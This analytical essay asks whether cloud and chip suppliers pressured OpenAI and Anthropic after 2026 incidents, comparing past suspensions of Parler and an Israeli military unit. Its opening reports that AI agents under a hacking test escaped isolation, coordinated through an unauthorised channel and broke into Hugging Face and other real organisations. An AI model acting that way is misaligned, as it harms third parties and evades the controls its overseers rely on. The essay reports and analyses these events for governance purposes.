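Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar failure. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

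These cases should have been easier for a cloud provider than a dispute over a safety policy, because the provider would not have had to decide whether safeguards were adequate or which of two executives spoke for the company. The large providers' standard policies forbid customers from breaking into other people's systems. If the agents ran on rented machines and the developer's negotiated contract kept that rule, the provider had clear legal grounds to suspend service. It also knew about the incidents once the developers disclosed them, if not earlier.

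No available evidence shows that Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle suspended service, opened an investigation or set new conditions after either incident. The three reports published on 26 August about the Hugging Face attack were by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and no compute supplier published one. Reports on Anthropic's October prospectus mention no new condition on the company's computing supply.

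A provider may have acted in private, for example by asking for logs, insisting that the developer run hacking tests on separate machines, or warning that a second incident would have consequences. Both sides would have had good reasons not to disclose this, and accounts of the attacks focus on the agents and the developers' safeguards. The lack of public reports makes a suspension unlikely, since customers would have noticed one, but it is weak evidence against a private warning.

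Suppliers also had less to do than the scale of the attack suggests. The break-in was over by the time OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. Both developers later paused some of their work. Suspending a customer mainly helps when the customer is still causing damage or refuses to stop, and a supplier could reasonably conclude that these two were already doing what it would have demanded.

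The size of the customer probably mattered as well. A small company whose software sent 700 attackers into another firm's computers would likely have lost its account before it could explain. OpenAI was one of Microsoft's largest customers, and Microsoft's own products ran on OpenAI's models. An abrupt suspension would also have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the test. That was a legitimate reason to hesitate, but hesitating was also in Microsoft's financial interest.

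In June, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive told the government. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July were more serious than a jailbreak found in a laboratory, because Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations, but there is no available evidence that Amazon contacted the government about them. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had announced the breaches itself, so Amazon had nothing new to report. If that is right, Amazon was willing to report its partner's safety problems to the government but left others to correct them.

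### Nvidia, owner of the victim

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. As OpenAI's main chip supplier, Nvidia already had an interest in selling it more chips. The purchase also gave Nvidia an interest in the security of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked less than two months earlier.

Nvidia had three ways to put pressure on OpenAI, but no available evidence shows that it has used any of them. It could have made its next deliveries depend on OpenAI isolating its tests properly, and OpenAI would have had to take that demand seriously while chips were scarce. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia could also press for compensation or change the platform's terms to keep automated agents out. However, it has promised to leave Hugging Face open, and excluding one of its largest chip customers would be in tension with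 that promise.

Nvidia has more to lose from a quarrel with OpenAI, which could put large chip orders at risk, than from a second break-in, which might embarrass Hugging Face and drive away some of its customers. Owning the victim gives Nvidia a reason to ask OpenAI for better safeguards, and probably puts it in a good position to ask, but does not make it much more likely to threaten to withhold chips.

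### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

The incidents so far involved safeguards that failed, but in February 2026 Anthropic deliberately loosened a safeguard. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a new model's dangers. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

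After that date, a supplier could not have enforced the old pledge, because it no longer existed, but it could have objected. Amazon and Google owned large stakes in Anthropic and talked to it constantly, and either could have said publicly that it had invested in a company that promised to stop. There is no available evidence that Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia commented. On the same day, the Secretary of War gave Anthropic his ultimatum over its limits on military use, and that dispute attracted most of the attention.

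Google, Amazon and SpaceX all started large supply contracts with Anthropic in April or May, after the change. The contracts show that the change did not deter these suppliers, but not that they approved of it, because negotiations over sums this large take months and may have begun before the change.

In March, two weeks after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Microsoft went to court over a dispute about two of Anthropic's limits. Those limits restricted what customers could do with Claude, and the government's reaction to them threatened products that Microsoft was selling. The promise had restricted what Anthropic could train, and keeping it might one day have delayed a model that Microsoft wanted to sell. Microsoft appears to have defended the limits and said nothing about the dropped promise, as a supplier guided only by its own revenue would have done. A supplier that thought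 Anthropic's new policy was an honest improvement, as Anthropic presumably did, would have done the same.

### Amazon and Parler

Cloud providers do cut off customers. Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, late on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon had sent the company 98 examples of violent posts since November, and gave it little more than a day's notice of the suspension.

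Amazon acted because it judged Parler's internal controls inadequate, although providers supposedly cannot assess a customer's controls. Parler had its own rules against inciting violence and planned to have volunteers remove the offending posts. Amazon did not believe this would work. It told the court that Parler had admitted to a backlog of 26,000 reports of posts that broke its rules, and it concluded that Parler had no effective process for complying with Amazon's terms.

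Still, Amazon was enforcing its own acceptable use policy. It would have objected to calls for murder on its servers even if Parler's rules had allowed them. Parler's failure to enforce its own rules mattered as evidence that the violations would continue.

Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler had not denied that it was violating the policy, and she thought the contract probably allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately for such a violation. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that a suspension is easier to defend when a clause in the provider's contract supports it. No known contract has a comparable clause about a developer's safety policy.

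### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence of the Israeli military using the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

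Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content. The reviewers used the company's business records, including its accounts and internal messages, and found support for parts of the Guardian's reporting, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. This is close to what Heim and colleagues thought a provider could learn from billing and technical data. The records showed large-scale use, but journalists with inside sources had to identify what it was for. Microsoft's first review, done without their report, had missed it.

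Microsoft switched off particular cloud storage and AI services for the Israeli military but kept it as a customer for other work, including cybersecurity. That limited the harm the decision did to Microsoft and to people who depended on the other services.

### Why these customers lost service

Amazon and Microsoft both had evidence they could use. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and the Guardian had already done the hardest part of Microsoft's investigation. Both companies also acted when inaction had become embarrassing. Amazon had known about violent posts on Parler for weeks, but it acted only after the Capitol attack, when Apple and Google were removing Parler's app. Microsoft faced employee protests as well as press coverage. It is unlikely that either company would have acted so quickly without the publicity.

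But evidence and publicity cannot be the whole explanation, since the attack on Hugging Face had plenty of both. The cases also differ in how much money was at stake. Parler was a small account for Amazon, and Microsoft gave up only part of one government's business, while suspending OpenAI or Anthropic would put a supplier's revenue, products and investments at risk all at once. The customers' conduct differed too. Parler had no credible plan to solve its problem, and the surveillance project was working as its owners intended, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had not meant their agents to attack anyone and changed their practices afterwards. Either difference could explain the suppliers' restraint, and there is no way yet to tell which does, because no large developer has refused to correct a serious failure.

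Cutting off a customer does not always stop the conduct. Parler was back online with another host in about five weeks. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of its August article and apparently planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. A frontier developer would find it much harder to move that quickly, because few suppliers have enough spare chips. The threat of suspension should therefore be more powerful against OpenAI than it was against Parler, but also more dangerous to use.

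A partial suspension like Microsoft's could avoid some of that danger. If a developer kept running hacking tests on badly isolated machines, its provider could disable the testing accounts and leave the ones that serve customers alone. The provider would lose little revenue and would not have to inspect the model. This would work only if the developer kept its tests in separate accounts, which a supplier could ask for in advance.
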